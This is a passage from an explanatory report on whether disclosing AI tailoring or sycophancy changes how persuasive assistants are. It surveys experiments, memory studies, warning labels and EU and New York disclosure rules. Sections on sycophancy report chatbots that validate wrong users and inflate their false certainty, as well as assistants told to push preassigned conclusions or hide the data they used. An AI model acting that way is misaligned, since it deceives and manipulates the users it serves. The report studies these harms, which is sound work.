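With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot lower when its ads were labeled than when they weren't. But they rated it as more helpful and credible with either kind of ad than with none. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain. Tang and colleagues also had no group with untargeted ads, so they couldn't test whether the label reduced the advantage of tailoring.

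### When the answer itself mentions the user

An assistant can also disclose tailoring in the answer itself, with a phrase like "Since you're a nurse". Two recent experiments used such answers, with different results.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to consider a flood barrier for a fictional city. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated. Everyone received the same arguments. For half of the participants, the assistant began its explanation with "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by their job, field of study or hobby, and then used analogies from that field. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone, which was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

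When the tone was neutral, the personal reference and analogies reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. When the tone was warm, they seemed to increase it by about 4 points, though this could easily be chance. They made no detectable difference to people's decisions about the experts' budget. In every group, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

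The experiment can't separate the effect of disclosing the tailoring from the effect of the tailoring itself, because the reference to the person's background always came with the analogies. The 7-point loss therefore may not mean that disclosure protects people. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring may have revealed an intent to persuade, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. They also suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made answers about 21 words longer and added nothing about the budget. The loss was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for length and readability.

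By contrast, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that tailoring that people noticed made an AI more influential. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in stocks ranked three anonymous drug companies as investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. In half of the conversations, it also had facts from the participant's questionnaire, including their age, job, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life.

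People noticed this tailoring. They rated the recommendations 5.57 out of 7 for seeming tailored to them and drawing on information about them, compared with 3.39 among people whose arguments weren't tailored. They also felt more influenced. Yet they were still more likely to change their ranking (59.2% against 35.0%), and they moved further toward the AI's ranking (1.48 against 0.98, out of a possible 4). Their trust in the AI was not detectably different, and they did not shift further toward the AI's favored stock when they rated how likely they were to invest.

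Rahman and colleagues argue that recognizing influence is different from resisting it. Their results show that recognition didn't cancel the advantage of tailoring, but not that it had no effect, because the replies that used personal facts also mentioned them. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers would have to compare these replies with ones that used the same facts without mentioning them.

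Tailoring moved people about 50% further toward the AI's ranking, whereas it added about 5% to the AI's effect in the political conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues. The new estimate is imprecise, with an increase of between 23% and 238% in the odds of a larger move. But if tailoring often adds this much in personal decisions, disclosure would have to counter a larger effect than the political experiments suggest.

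The two experiments may have had different results because the personal facts were relevant to the decision in only one of them. Age and income affect how much investment risk someone can afford to take, but a love of gardening has no bearing on a city's flood budget. Similarly, in the Facebook ads for hard seltzer, telling women that they were the target seemed to reduce clicks only when the ad gave no relevant reason. An assistant might therefore become more persuasive by openly using relevant facts and less persuasive by mentioning irrelevant ones. However, the experiments also used different tasks and measures, so relevance may not explain the difference.

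### Where the information came from

In the bookstore and art gallery experiments by Kim, Barasz and John, people found ads less appealing when told that the ads used data from another website or inferences about them. Telling people that the data came from the same website, or from information they had stated themselves, made no detectable difference, and similar explanations increased clicks on the loyalty-program sites. If people respond to assistants in the same way, a notice that an answer used saved memory should do little to reduce the answer's influence, because most of that memory comes from what users typed into the same service.

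ChatGPT's memory partly fits that description. Dash and colleagues found that only 84% of its entries were directly grounded in what the user had written. Almost all the memory updates in their data happened without a request from the user, as did 95.36% of the 7,051 updates analyzed in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026).

Someone who mentions diabetes while asking an assistant for a recipe may not expect it to affect a later answer about travel insurance. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. The figure is approximate because they used GPT-4o to identify this information, and its labels agreed with human ones about three-quarters of the time.

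Some people also object to how information moves within a single service. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of personalization in software development, 14 participants looked through their saved ChatGPT memories. They generally found the memories accurate, but several noticed outdated entries or details from one-off conversations. Some were comfortable with ChatGPT remembering a coding project but not personal information.

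A notice should cause little resistance when users remember giving the information and expect the assistant to use it for this kind of question. It should cause more when it reveals that the assistant used an inference, a remark the user had forgotten, or data from another service. Users who resist would probably trust the answer less as a whole.

People can still welcome data from elsewhere if it is part of what they signed up for. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used readings from a wearable ring. Participants noticed the chatbot's memory and felt that it made the chatbot more personal, and one person in the comparison group suggested adding a wearable. But the chatbot also made mistakes, such as telling one participant that they had slept badly when they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. A notice that identified the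 data would help users catch errors like this, even if it didn't make them warier of persuasion.

### When the notice makes the answer seem more useful

A tailoring disclosure may also work as a recommendation. Targeting notices did so in experiments by Summers, Smith and Reczek when the notices implied something plausible about the person. An assistant often has better grounds than an advertiser for describing the user. If it says "I chose this because you have two small children," and that reason is true and relevant, the user has reason to take the advice seriously.

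The same sentence could weaken the advice if it is false. Caffier and colleagues suggest that falsely tailored charity appeals can do worse than generic ones because a message seems less relevant when readers think it is meant for someone else. A specific notice would make such a mismatch easier to see, so it might protect people from mistaken tailoring while making accurate tailoring more persuasive.

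People who ask for help may also have little reason to treat the notice as a warning. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing that a campaign had instructed the chatbot to change people's opinions halved its effect. A notice like "I used your saved preferences" doesn't reveal any aim to persuade. Users seldom questioned an advice chatbot's intentions even when Smith and colleagues had given it harmful hidden aims. Clients who learn that a human adviser has a conflict of interest sometimes still discount the advice too little, and a profile notice doesn't mention a conflict at all.

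The relationship-advice experiment by Akbulut and colleagues complicates this prediction. Participants sought advice and supplied the personal information themselves, yet at first they reported following less of the advice when the assistant was personalized. The assistant did not mention the questionnaire, so participants may have found it hard to explain what it knew about them. A notice could have made the personalization seem more reasonable, which would have increased the advice's influence.

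### The hundredth notice

Experiments usually measure the effect of a notice within minutes, but someone who uses an assistant every day could see the same notice hundreds of times. No published study appears to have measured how people's responses to a tailoring disclosure change over that many answers. They would probably pay less attention to it, but the evidence is indirect. In the research that Eisend and colleagues reviewed, sponsorship labels harmed brand attitudes less in later years, perhaps because people got used to the labels.

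The relationship-advice experiment repeated the personalization over five days but didn't repeatedly show users a label, so it doesn't measure how quickly people stop noticing one. Its estimates imply that the gap in advice uptake between the questionnaire and control groups shrank from 0.39 points after the first session to about 0.19 after the fifth. The gap between the control group and the group whose assistant remembered earlier sessions didn't detectably change. People may get used to some kinds of personalization faster than others.

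Even users who keep reading may learn little from a notice that appears too often. Suppose an assistant draws on a profile in 60 of 100 answers, but the profile changes its recommendation in only three. If all 60 answers carry the same notice, only one notice in 20 marks a changed recommendation. A user who checks a few and finds nothing important has good reason to stop checking. If the notice appeared only on the three changed recommendations, it would be worth reading each time.

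To be that selective, an assistant would have to detect when the profile had made a difference. It could generate a second answer without the profile and compare the two, but that would take more computing, and the answers might differ by chance. The comparison would also miss cases where the profile changed the argument but not the recommendation, as in the stock experiment.

Repeated notices could also have the opposite effect if they help people learn how tailoring works. Rahman and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to personalization might help users recognize and resist it. Notices that each identified a different fact from the profile and how it changed the answer would give users more to learn from than a standard sentence.

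### Predictions for profile-based tailoring

Every prediction in the table is an inference. Confidence refers only to whether an answer becomes more or less influential, since none of the evidence reliably shows by how much.

| Condition | Predicted effect of the notice | Main supporting finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave this assistant the information and expects it to be used | Little change, or a slight increase in influence | Naming stated or same-site data did not detectably reduce interest in ads | Moderate |
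| The notice reveals an unexpected inference or outside source | Less influence, mostly through a general discount | Naming such sources lowered interest in ads by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations | Moderate for the appeal of the advice, low for beliefs |
| The notice names a fact that is true and relevant to the choice | More influence | People were more interested in an ad when they thought it reflected their behavior | Low |
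| The notice names a fact that is wrong or irrelevant | Less influence | Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in one experiment | Low |
| The same notice appears on every answer | A weaker effect over time | Sponsorship labels had smaller effects on brand attitudes in later studies | Moderate that it fades, low on how fast |
| The user asked for help, and the notice reveals no aim | A smaller loss of influence than from an intent disclosure | Revealing a chatbot's persuasive aim halved its effect in one experiment | Moderate |

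Several of these conditions can apply at once. For example, if an inference is both unexpected and accurate, a notice might make users uneasy about the assistant while also convincing them that its advice suits them. The evidence doesn't show which reaction would be stronger.

The stock-ranking task would be a practical setting for a two-by-two test of the notice. Suppose that the notice halved the 24.2-point gap in how many people changed their rankings, without affecting people who received untailored arguments. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about

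√(0.95 / *n*).

With 500 people per group, the standard error would be about 4.4 percentage points, giving roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 12.1-point reduction. The experiment would need about 2,000 people, far fewer than the tens of thousands needed to study the much smaller advantage in political conversations. Two more groups, one with the notice and one without, could receive arguments that used the same personal facts without mentioning them. That would show whether a notice works differently when people can't already see the tailoring in the answer.

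## Does it help to know that an answer follows one's own stated views?

An assistant that tailors its answer to an opinion the user has just stated, such as a complaint about rent control, confirms that opinion instead of trying to change it. A notice that the answer was tailored would reveal no data the user hadn't just supplied, but it could correct the belief that the assistant reached the same conclusion independently.

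### What agreement is worth

Suppose that a user is 50% sure of an opinion. An independent adviser says "you're right" 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% of the time when the user is wrong. If *a* and *b* are these two rates, agreement should raise the user's confidence to

*a* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.80 / 1.10 ≈ 73%.

If an assistant agrees 95% of the time when the user is right and 80% of the time when the user is wrong, its agreement should raise the user's confidence from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 / 1.75). A user who mistakes the assistant for the independent adviser ends up 19 points too confident.

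| Adviser | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Justified confidence after agreement | Justified confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Sycophantic assistant | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Agreeable but discerning assistant | 95% | 35% | 73% | 7% |

The discerning assistant also agrees more readily than the independent adviser, but it still corrects most people who are wrong, so its agreement is equally strong evidence. The notice "tailored to your views" could appear on either assistant's answers. It doesn't give the rates at which the assistant agrees with people who are right and with people who are wrong, so the user can't tell whether to be 54% or 73% sure. Ignoring the assistant would also be a mistake, because disagreement from an assistant that rarely disagrees is strong evidence that the user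 is wrong.

It would help users to know even one number, how often the assistant agrees with people. If half of all users are right, the sycophantic assistant agrees with 87.5% of all users. Someone who knew only that figure could work out that the assistant's agreement justifies at most 57% confidence (0.5 / 0.875) in being right, even if the assistant never contradicts a user who is right.

### How often assistants agree

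Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest other possible causes of sycophancy, such as models treating a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that sycophancy can increase sharply when a model has a memory profile of the user. The UK AI Security Institute found that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain, so models may push back least on the people who are least likely to question themselves.

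One way to measure sycophancy is to state an opinion and count how often the model's answer matches it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's view 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language-processing research. Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement reduced this to 54.8%. The same instructions raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9% when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

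Another method compares models with human judges. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report on 11 models, including GPT-5, that they tested in 2025. They gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

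This 51% is an estimate of *b*, the rate at which the models agree with people who are wrong. Even if the models sided with every writer who was right, their support would justify raising a writer's confidence that they are right from 50% to only 66%. But Reddit's verdict is a rough guide to who is right, and *b* will differ for other kinds of question.

Measured rates also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that the term covers behaviors ranging from accepting false claims to praising users excessively. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to show good listening, and a standard test then flagged almost all of them as validating. A warning based on such a test could appear on an answer that politely disagreed with the user.

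### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot treated their actions as justified rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants trusted the agreeing AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again.

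However, the other chatbot told people that they were wrong, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from agreement and how much from criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks: a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides, or no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not lead participants to blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. The effects on people's judgment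 may therefore be smaller than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest.

Batista and Griffiths found a clearer effect on certainty. Their 557 participants tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds the chatbot showed them another sequence. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100 as their guesses failed. Among those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points.

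Those results closely resembled the results for a chatbot told to choose sequences that fit the person's guess. If someone guesses "increases by 2", the sequence 8-10-12 seems to confirm it, but the chatbot chose that sequence because of the guess. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who thinks such examples are independent will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. A notice that the examples followed their guess might have helped participants, because they could have asked for one that didn't fit.

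Agreement doesn't always mislead people, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people some of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet chatting with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made people more accurate on decisions that had a correct answer.

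Apparently the AI still raised enough points that people hadn't considered. Making it more sycophantic weakened this benefit, but even then people ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. These participants received arguments as well as a verdict, so they learned more than they would have from just "you're right". If a notice had led them to dismiss the AI, some of their decisions would probably have been worse.

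### Do people notice the flattery?

People often don't notice that an answer follows their own stated views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, reports that people described agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as objective about equally often. In a study by Bo and colleagues (2025), most of the 24 people who solved technical problems with chatbots failed to detect excessive sycophancy.

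Others may notice the difference and prefer the sycophantic AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

This preference has limits. Naveed and Fain's participants found the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini more respectful and satisfying than the accuracy-focused one, but they didn't rate extra-sycophantic versions any higher. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyable.

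*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognized sycophancy from flattering words, then changed their settings, asked the model to find gaps in their thinking or switched to another assistant. But these methods depend on the flattery being obvious. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang that distinguishes flattery from "opinion adaptation", in which the AI gradually moves toward the user's position. A disclosure might be more useful for opinion adaptation, which has no compliments to alert the user.

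### Warning people about agreement

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a disclosure, an experiment with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict with the same kind of sycophantic GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues had used. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat stating that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and a fourth group's also warned that this harms relationships and well-being.

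The table shows how the last two labels changed people's responses compared with no label, in standard deviations. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
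| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Neither label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But these results don't establish the title's claim that warnings don't shift the AI's influence. The researchers planned to conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and three of the four intervals for these outcomes include larger improvements. The drop in people's belief that they were right is also close in size to the drop in perceived objectivity, so the experiment doesn't establish that the labels changed one more than the other.

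The labels still seem weak compared with the effect they were meant to counter. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, the gap in how right people felt was 1.03 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from its confidence interval. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would remove about a seventh of that gap, and one of 0.20 about a third. These rough shares would be larger if the comparison were with a neutral AI instead of a critical one.

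Everyone in the labeling experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether the warnings would have reduced trust in an honest one just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings likewise failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning, by contrast, roughly halved attitude change when a chatbot mostly argued against people's views. The direction of the argument may explain the difference, since people have less reason to look for flaws in an answer they like. But the warning also mentioned manipulation, which the sycophancy labels did not, and Orchinik and Rand measured political attitudes rather than people's opinions of their own behavior.

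#### Why a rational user might still be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who repeatedly states an opinion to a chatbot. The chatbot replies each time with either a random fact or whatever best supports the opinion, true or not. In half of the simulations where every reply was chosen to support the opinion, a user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial became at least 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds.

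They then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often. This user became falsely certain much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user could detect the pattern and discount the replies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made it *more* misleading for this user, probably because selective facts are harder to recognize than invented ones.

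These simulations suggest that a warning is worth giving, and that its usefulness depends on whether people can learn the missing rate from experience. Real users would find this harder than the simulated user, who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies and remembered every one.

### A more informative disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that people often mistake an assistant's agreement for an outside opinion. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Correcting that impression could therefore reduce the effect, although people may have called the adviser objective because they liked its verdict.

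The main argument against relying on disclosure is that people have little motive to resist answers they welcome, and forewarning research seldom tested such answers. The labels also didn't detectably change how understood and validated people felt. If sycophancy influences people through that feeling, telling them where the feeling comes from may do little to reduce that influence.

A disclosure about the particular answer might work better than a general warning. As with a profile, the assistant could check whether its conclusion changes without the user's opinion, or with the opposite one, and report the result. If it would have agreed with either opinion, *a* equals *b*, and its agreement is no evidence. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests a similar comparison for detecting sycophancy, and proposes that models offer other perspectives when they detect it.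 But a changed conclusion wouldn't always be a sign of sycophancy, because a user who explains their opinion may also give the assistant relevant facts.

No published experiment appears to have shown users this kind of comparison, but results from the number game hint that it could help. When Batista and Griffiths had the chatbot choose sequences that contradicted people's guesses, their confidence fell by an average of 20.6 points and 14.1% of them found the rule, more than twice the share who did with ordinary GPT-5.1.

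## What do laws and products now tell users, and does the evidence support it?

In the European Union, an AI assistant must let users know that it is an AI. If it recommends tires because of a user's holiday photos, the EU's main transparency rules for AI and advertising don't require it to disclose that it used the photos. Rules on disclosing the use of personal data mostly cover ads, so companies largely decide what to reveal about ordinary answers.

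### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces its text as amended that July. Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know by the first interaction that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The amendment didn't delay this duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

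The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice must make clear that the chatbot isn't human. Calling it an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, health advice and AI companions. A chatbot open to the general public can't rely on the exception for obvious cases.

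The Commission hopes that this information will help people decide how far to trust a chatbot. The evidence gives little reason to expect this for assistants that people open themselves. The identity label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed to test this rule had no detectable effect on persuasion. The evidence for the rule is stronger where people might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, as in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues.

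The Commission also expects AI agents that book, negotiate or buy things to disclose whom they are acting for. For example, a tire shop's sales agent would have to name the shop, which is close to a sponsorship disclosure. This may be more useful than the identity notice, because people in the Vienna voting game benefited from learning whose interests a sender shared. But Article 50 doesn't mention this duty, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

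The AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of tailoring in its rule on emotion recognition. An organization using a chatbot like the one in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which adapted to people's heart rate and pupil size, would probably have to tell users that the sensing was on. According to the European Commission, the organization wouldn't have to explain what the sensing was for, so users might still not know how the chatbot was using the signals. The rule also covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, so it doesn't require disclosure when an assistant infers from what someone types that they are anxious about money.

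### What political ads must reveal

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 requires each political ad to carry a prominent label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, anyone who controls the sponsor, and any election the ad concerns. The label must also state whether the advertiser targeted the ad. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

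A fuller notice has to include the ad's cost and, if the advertiser used personal data, the groups it targeted, the kinds of data it used, its reasons for choosing them and the role of AI. This combines a sponsorship disclosure with a tailoring disclosure, but the tailoring disclosure covers only why a person received the ad, not how its wording differs from what other people saw.

Experiments on similar labels, such as Gordon and colleagues' yellow banner, suggest that these disclosures will do little on their own. *Shielding citizens?* found some promise in labels based on proposed laws, but concluded that the results also show the limits of transparency aimed at users.

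The regulation doesn't rely on notices alone, because it also limits the data that advertisers may use:

- They may target people only with data that the organization responsible collected from those people.
- Each person must have given explicit consent for political advertising in particular.
- Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their health, religion or political opinions.
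- They may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

These limits rule out most data from outside sources, the kind that put people off in Kim and colleagues' bookstore experiment, and they don't depend on voters reading a notice. Under the regulation, a party could apparently still match ads to people's openness to experience, as Carrella and colleagues did, if those people had filled in its personality questionnaire and consented.

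Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. As a result, the platforms where the labels would have reached the most people no longer show paid political ads to EU voters. This removes the tailored ads, but it also takes away a cheap way for little-known candidates to reach voters.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. That seems right for an assistant that answers a question about rent control without speaking for a party or trying to influence a vote. A party's own chatbot is a less clear case, because the definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means" on a party's behalf, including by the party's own staff.

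### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to identify each ad, say who is behind it and who paid for it, and tell people the main parameters used to choose who sees it. A separate article requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems select and rank posts or videos.

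On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, this will require OpenAI to assess the risks of its service, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a repository of its ads. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its EU users, and that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but regulators haven't settled this.

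The designation doesn't by itself bring ChatGPT under Article 26, which is in the section on online platforms. Very large search engines must, however, offer a version without profiling of any recommender system they use. If regulators decided that choosing what to include in an answer counts as recommending, users could gain a right to an untailored answer. That would considerably stretch rules written for feeds and search results.

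The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to cover unfair personalization. It was not in force in December 2026, so it adds no duties yet. The table shows what the existing EU rules cover.

| Rule | What people must be able to learn | Kind of disclosure | Does it cover an assistant's ordinary answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, interactive systems | They are dealing with an AI | Identity | Yes |
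| AI Act, emotion recognition | The system is in operation | Limited tailoring disclosure | Only if it infers emotions from biometric data |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsor, cost and main targeting parameters | Sponsorship and tailoring | No, unless the answer is political advertising |
| DSA, ads on platforms | Advertiser, payer and main targeting parameters | Sponsorship and tailoring | No |
| DSA, recommender systems | Main parameters for choosing and ranking content | General tailoring disclosure | Probably not |

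### A notice on personalized prices

New York requires a more direct notice, though it concerns prices. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in effect since November 2025, covers many businesses that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. They must state near the price, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

The notice doesn't reveal which data the business used or whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. An experiment in Ireland and Chile, published by the OECD in 2021, gives little reason to expect the notice to make much difference. Even prominent notices did little to help people recognize personalized pricing and had no clear effect on what they bought.

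Shoppers are still in a better position than people using an assistant, because they can compare the price with another store's. Someone who learns that an assistant tailored its argument for a ballot measure has nothing similar to compare it with.

### How assistants label ads and memory

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to eight other countries by August. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads, usually below an answer and clearly labeled. OpenAI doesn't accept political ads or place ads near conversations about health or politics, and it says ads don't influence answers.

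ChatGPT users can select "About this ad" in a menu to learn why they are seeing an ad. They can also turn off personalized ads, or stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory to choose ads, but they will still see ads based on the current conversation. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In late August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalizing their ads.

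Everyone can see the label saying that an ad is sponsored, but users have to click further to see the disclosure about tailoring. Few are likely to do so, judging by Tang and colleagues' experiment. Users might ask the chatbot instead, as more participants in that experiment did, but ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it.

OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. This could mean that people understand the label and accept the ads, or that they barely notice them.

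OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, but the answers can still affect which ads a user sees. If a user has personalized ads turned on, OpenAI can choose ads based on the current conversation, including ChatGPT's personalized replies. Suppose ChatGPT recommends winter tires because it remembers a ski trip. An ad for winter tires might then appear below the answer, and the user could take it as a second, independent reason to buy them.

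Disclosures about individual answers are less consistent. Woodward wrote in the announcement of Personal Intelligence that Gemini will try to mention or explain the connected data it used, and that users can ask when it doesn't. Explanations this specific could help users catch mistakes, but accurate ones could also make the advice more persuasive.

Article 50 also wouldn't stop a developer from instructing an assistant not to mention the data it has, as Google DeepMind did in its relationship-advice experiment.

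### Alternatives to a notice

An assistant could show users the answer it would have given without their profile. They can already approximate this comparison by repeating a question in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which doesn't use memory, or by having Gemini regenerate an answer without personalization.

A single comparison can mislead, however, because assistants don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that an assistant recommends all-weather tires in 70% of answers without a profile and in 90% with one. One answer of each kind will give different recommendations

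0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time.

If the profile had no effect and both rates were 70%, the two answers would differ *more* often:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time.

A user who saw two different answers would therefore have no reason to think the profile had mattered. The assistant would have to generate many answers of each kind and report the two rates. That would take a lot of computation for an everyday question but might be worthwhile for a question about a large investment.

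Turning personalization off removes the profile's influence, so users don't have to estimate it. But this protects only people who use the switch, and they lose advice that suits them. The assistant can also still agree with an opinion the user has just typed.

Legal limits on using personal data, like those for political ads, would protect everyone, including people who never open the settings. How much they would help depends on how much tailoring adds to persuasion. It added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations but much more in Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment. Yet people choosing investments have good reasons to want an assistant to know their age and income. Limiting only particular uses, such as drawing on health data to sell insurance, would preserve more of the useful advice than a general ban.

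For persuasion that doesn't depend on a profile, there is better evidence for disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions, which comes from the card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. They suggest that the political advertising regulation would be a better model for chatbot rules than the AI Act's identity notice, because the regulation requires information about who is trying to influence people and how.

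If such disclosures were open to audit, as they propose, an auditor could compare the card with the chatbot's actual instructions, but that comparison would miss anything the model learned in training. A developer could train a model to be persuasive without writing "persuade the user" in its instructions, and sycophancy often appears without any instruction to agree. An auditor would have to test the chatbot's answers to find such behavior.

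### Disclosure to people other than the user

A disclosure can also help people who never read it if a rival, journalist or researcher does. King makes this argument about political campaigns in *Microtargeted Political Ads*, a 2022 law review article. A candidate could use precise targeting to show one group an ad sympathetic to refugees and another group an ad warning against them. Neither group would see the contradiction, and opponents couldn't respond to ads they didn't know about.

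King focuses on the United States, where the First Amendment makes it hard to restrict political speech. According to one analysis King cites, courts upheld only 24% of the campaign speech restrictions they judged by their strictest standard. King therefore expects courts to strike down bans on microtargeted political ads and recommends requiring campaigns to disclose their targeting.

In a voting game by van Gils and colleagues, minority voters gained most from disclosure when messages were also public, which gives this argument some experimental support. Publishing targeted ads afterward protects voters less, since they may already have acted on the ads, but it lets other people compare the messages and respond.

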